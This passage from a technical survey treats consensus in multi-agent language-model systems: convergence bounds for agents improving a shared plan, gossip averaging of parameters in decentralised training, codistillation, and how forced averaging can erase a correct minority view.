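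Their main theorem nevertheless looks familiar. Let G_K be the gap between the current plan's loss and the lowest possible loss after K rounds. Then

E[G_K] ≤ (1 − α)^K G_0 + (B/α) · (1 − (1 − α)^K)

This bound has the same form as the earlier bound on the spread, with α in place of κ and B in place of 2δ. A small G means that the plan is good, whereas a small spread means only that the agents agree.

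The proof needs three assumptions. First, each agent's information about how its changes affect the other parts must be accurate enough, both for the best available change and for the one it proposes. Second, each agent's search must capture, on average, at least a fixed share of the improvement available to it. Third, whenever the plan can be improved, agents acting alone must be able to achieve at least a fixed share of the remaining improvement. This excludes situations in which two agents must change their parts at the same time to improve the plan.

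Ilin and Richtárik certified all three on an artificial task with 48 yes-or-no variables, using a simple search program as the agents. All 2,000 runs with accurate information reached the optimum, and the average gap stayed below the bound throughout.

They also had three GPT-OSS-120B agents route nine robots across a grid without collisions. They could measure the constants only in the situations that the runs reached. On average, a search captured about two thirds of the available improvement. At the start of every round, the agents acting alone could achieve at least 43 percent of the remaining improvement on one map and 70 percent on the other. But six finished plans were stuck because only a joint change would have improved them.

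When Ilin and Richtárik measured the constants in each round, the bound held in every round of every run. Constants averaged over ten runs also gave a valid bound on the average gap of the other ten, which were held out. This is stronger evidence than Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas offer, but the held-out runs used the same maps, model and prompts. Ilin and Richtárik state that they cannot certify the assumption about search for language models.

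The information about other agents mattered more than any of the constants. The team produced a collision-free plan in all 40 runs with this information but in only 2 of the 20 runs without it, although the verifier still checked every proposal.

### Averaging parameters during training

So far the models' parameters have stayed fixed while the agents talked, but models can also influence one another during training. Several copies of a model can train on different data, and from time to time each replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its peers'. This step satisfies the averaging assumption exactly, and a program performs it with weights the developer chose. Engineers call the method gossip when each copy exchanges parameters with only a few others.

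Between exchanges, the copies train separately and drift apart again. As *SeedFlood* (2026) notes, limited gossip therefore leaves some disagreement, especially in large or poorly connected networks. Here, training corresponds to δ and mixing to κ.

Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, work this out for a method with two mixing steps. The first averages parameters while the copies carry on training. The second averages their latest changes and makes them wait. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the shares of squared disagreement that survive each step. In a simplified model of training, the average squared distance between two copies is at most

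2 η² σ² H · (1 + ρ₂/(1 − ρ₁))

where η is the size of a training step, σ² limits the randomness of the steps, and H is the number of steps between exchanges. As ρ₁ approaches one, the first step mixes less and less and the bound grows without limit, just as 2δ/κ does when κ approaches zero. Smaller training steps reduce the disagreement.

Eight copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters were trained on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The output distance compares each copy's word probabilities with those of the averaged model.

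| Parameters | Changes | Perplexity | Largest parameter distance | Largest output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | All copies | 18.65 | 65.5 | 0.21 |
| All copies | Random pairs | 18.80 | 106.5 | 0.22 |
| Random pairs | Random pairs | 19.37 | 234.8 | 0.24 |
| All copies | No averaging | 19.42 | 145.1 | 0.34 |

The parameter distances follow the order that the theory predicts, but they are a poor measure of how differently the models behave. The copies in the third row have much more distant parameters than those in the last row, but more similar outputs. Jumps in output distance also tended to coincide with training instability, which parameter distance tracked less well. A consensus theorem about parameters therefore doesn't establish how similar the models' answers are.

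The peers can also change every round, as in *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), which assigns them at random. Each copy of the model sends only a small share of its parameters, for example 6.25 percent to each of two peers. It averages each parameter over its own value and any values its peers sent, so every parameter has its own changing network. If no peer sends a parameter, peers get no weight for it in that round. Changes that a copy doesn't send accumulate in a buffer, which makes it more likely to send those parameters later. With 32 copies of a 134-million-parameter model, *SPICE* reached a lower validation loss than the other decentralised methods tested, with less communication.

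*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise argues that averaging with one or two neighbours is more efficient than averaging over all copies of the model. So sparse, changing links are a normal way to save bandwidth in training, although they are a concern when designing a discussion group.

Even in these systems, only the mixing step is a pure weighted average. SPICE and Factored Gossip DiLoCo then apply momentum, which moves each copy further in the direction of its earlier changes and can take it past the average.

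### Training models toward each other's outputs

In mutual learning, several models are trained together, each both to fit its data and to match the others' predicted probabilities. Codistillation does the same with models that train in parallel, often using slightly outdated versions of each other. The models can have different architectures, since they exchange only predictions. Training moves each model's parameters in a direction that should bring its output closer to the others', rather than averaging the predictions directly, and the resulting averaging weight depends on the model's current state.

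Averaging the parameters of two models can change an output they already agree on. For example, if a model with parameters a and b outputs a × b, copies with parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output 1, but averaging their parameters gives (0, 0), which outputs 0. Training each copy toward the other's output would change nothing, since the outputs already match. SPICE starts all copies from identical parameters, which makes such a mismatch in parameters less likely.

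Training the model toward a peer's output by gradient descent on half the squared difference, with a step size of 0.1, can produce either an ordinary average or an update that no weight matrix allows. A model at (1, 1) whose peer outputs 0 moves to (0.9, 0.9). Its output falls from 1 to 0.81, so its realized weight r is 0.19, an ordinary average. A model at (4, 4) whose peer outputs 15 moves to (3.6, 3.6). Its output falls by 3.04, from 16 to 12.96, although the peer's output is only 1 away, so r is 3.04, which no weight matrix allows.

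Smaller steps would prevent the overshoot, and the theorem for changing links might then apply if r also stayed above a fixed minimum. But a real language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so a step that brings two models closer on one question can move them apart on another. Each model's own data also keeps pulling it back, which may preserve some disagreement, as different built-in opinions do.

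Vojnović's experiment comes close to this kind of training. Three copies of a small language model each learned to favour a different quality that people had rated in responses. In every round, each copy was also penalized for moving away from its neighbours' current output probabilities. The theory predicts which of two responses the group will favour, based on each agent's influence and its β. After 25 rounds, the group's combined probabilities favoured the predicted response on 94 percent of prompts in one setting and 93 percent in another. These were the prompts on which simply adding up the three ratings would have picked the other response, so the weights affected the result.

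The prediction held even though the copies took only approximate training steps, which violates the theory's strictest assumption. But the experiment tracked the probabilities of two given responses, not what the models would write themselves. It also tested which direction the group moved, not how much its members disagreed. In the theorem behind the experiment, all agents eventually give the winning response a probability close to 1, while the gaps between their log-odds generally settle at constant values above zero. Such a group therefore reaches consensus when measured by probabilities, but generally not when measured by log-odds.

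### What a forced average can lose

Suppose nine agents give a true claim a probability of 0.1, and a tenth, who has found the proof, gives it 0.95. Averaging with equal weights brings everyone to 0.185, so the group agrees but loses the one correct answer. Fixed weights give an agent's estimate the same influence whether the agent has a proof or is guessing. In a free discussion, the tenth agent might have shown the others the proof and moved them all to 0.95.

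Averaging cannot reach the right answer if no agent starts near it, and Pokharel and Dantu point out that anchoring agents to their first opinions doesn't change this. If every agent initially gives the correct diagnosis a probability of at most 0.3, averaging will never raise it above 0.3, even if the discussion turns up decisive evidence. A program that moves proposals back into the group's current range would remove the updates that the evidence justifies.

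When the Qwen2.5-3B agents in Dhayalkar's groups discussed a false claim, they lowered their belief in it. DeGroot's rule, applied to the same starting opinions and meetings, pulled the group back up toward its starting average. Forced averaging would have made this group more wrong, but it might have helped on the true claim, because the agents' belief in that claim also ended below 0.5.

Whether a minority view survives also depends on what the group averages. In one of Vojnović's examples, one agent strongly prefers the first response, while two others, who together have three quarters of the influence, mildly prefer the second. The first response wins by 1.5 to 0.75 if the rule adds up the strength of the preferences, but the second wins if the rule counts only how often each response would win a comparison. Adding up strength protects a minority with good reasons, but also lets an agent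 gain influence by exaggerating.

The robot-routing team avoids this choice because the verifier checks whether each proposal is good, so one agent's improvement can be adopted even if no other agent suggested anything like it. When the coordinator merged all changes without this check, the plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds on one map and 37 of 148 on the other. For questions without a verifier, a developer can at least store each agent's first answer before any averaging starts, so that a person or a later check can still find an answer that was lost in the averaging.
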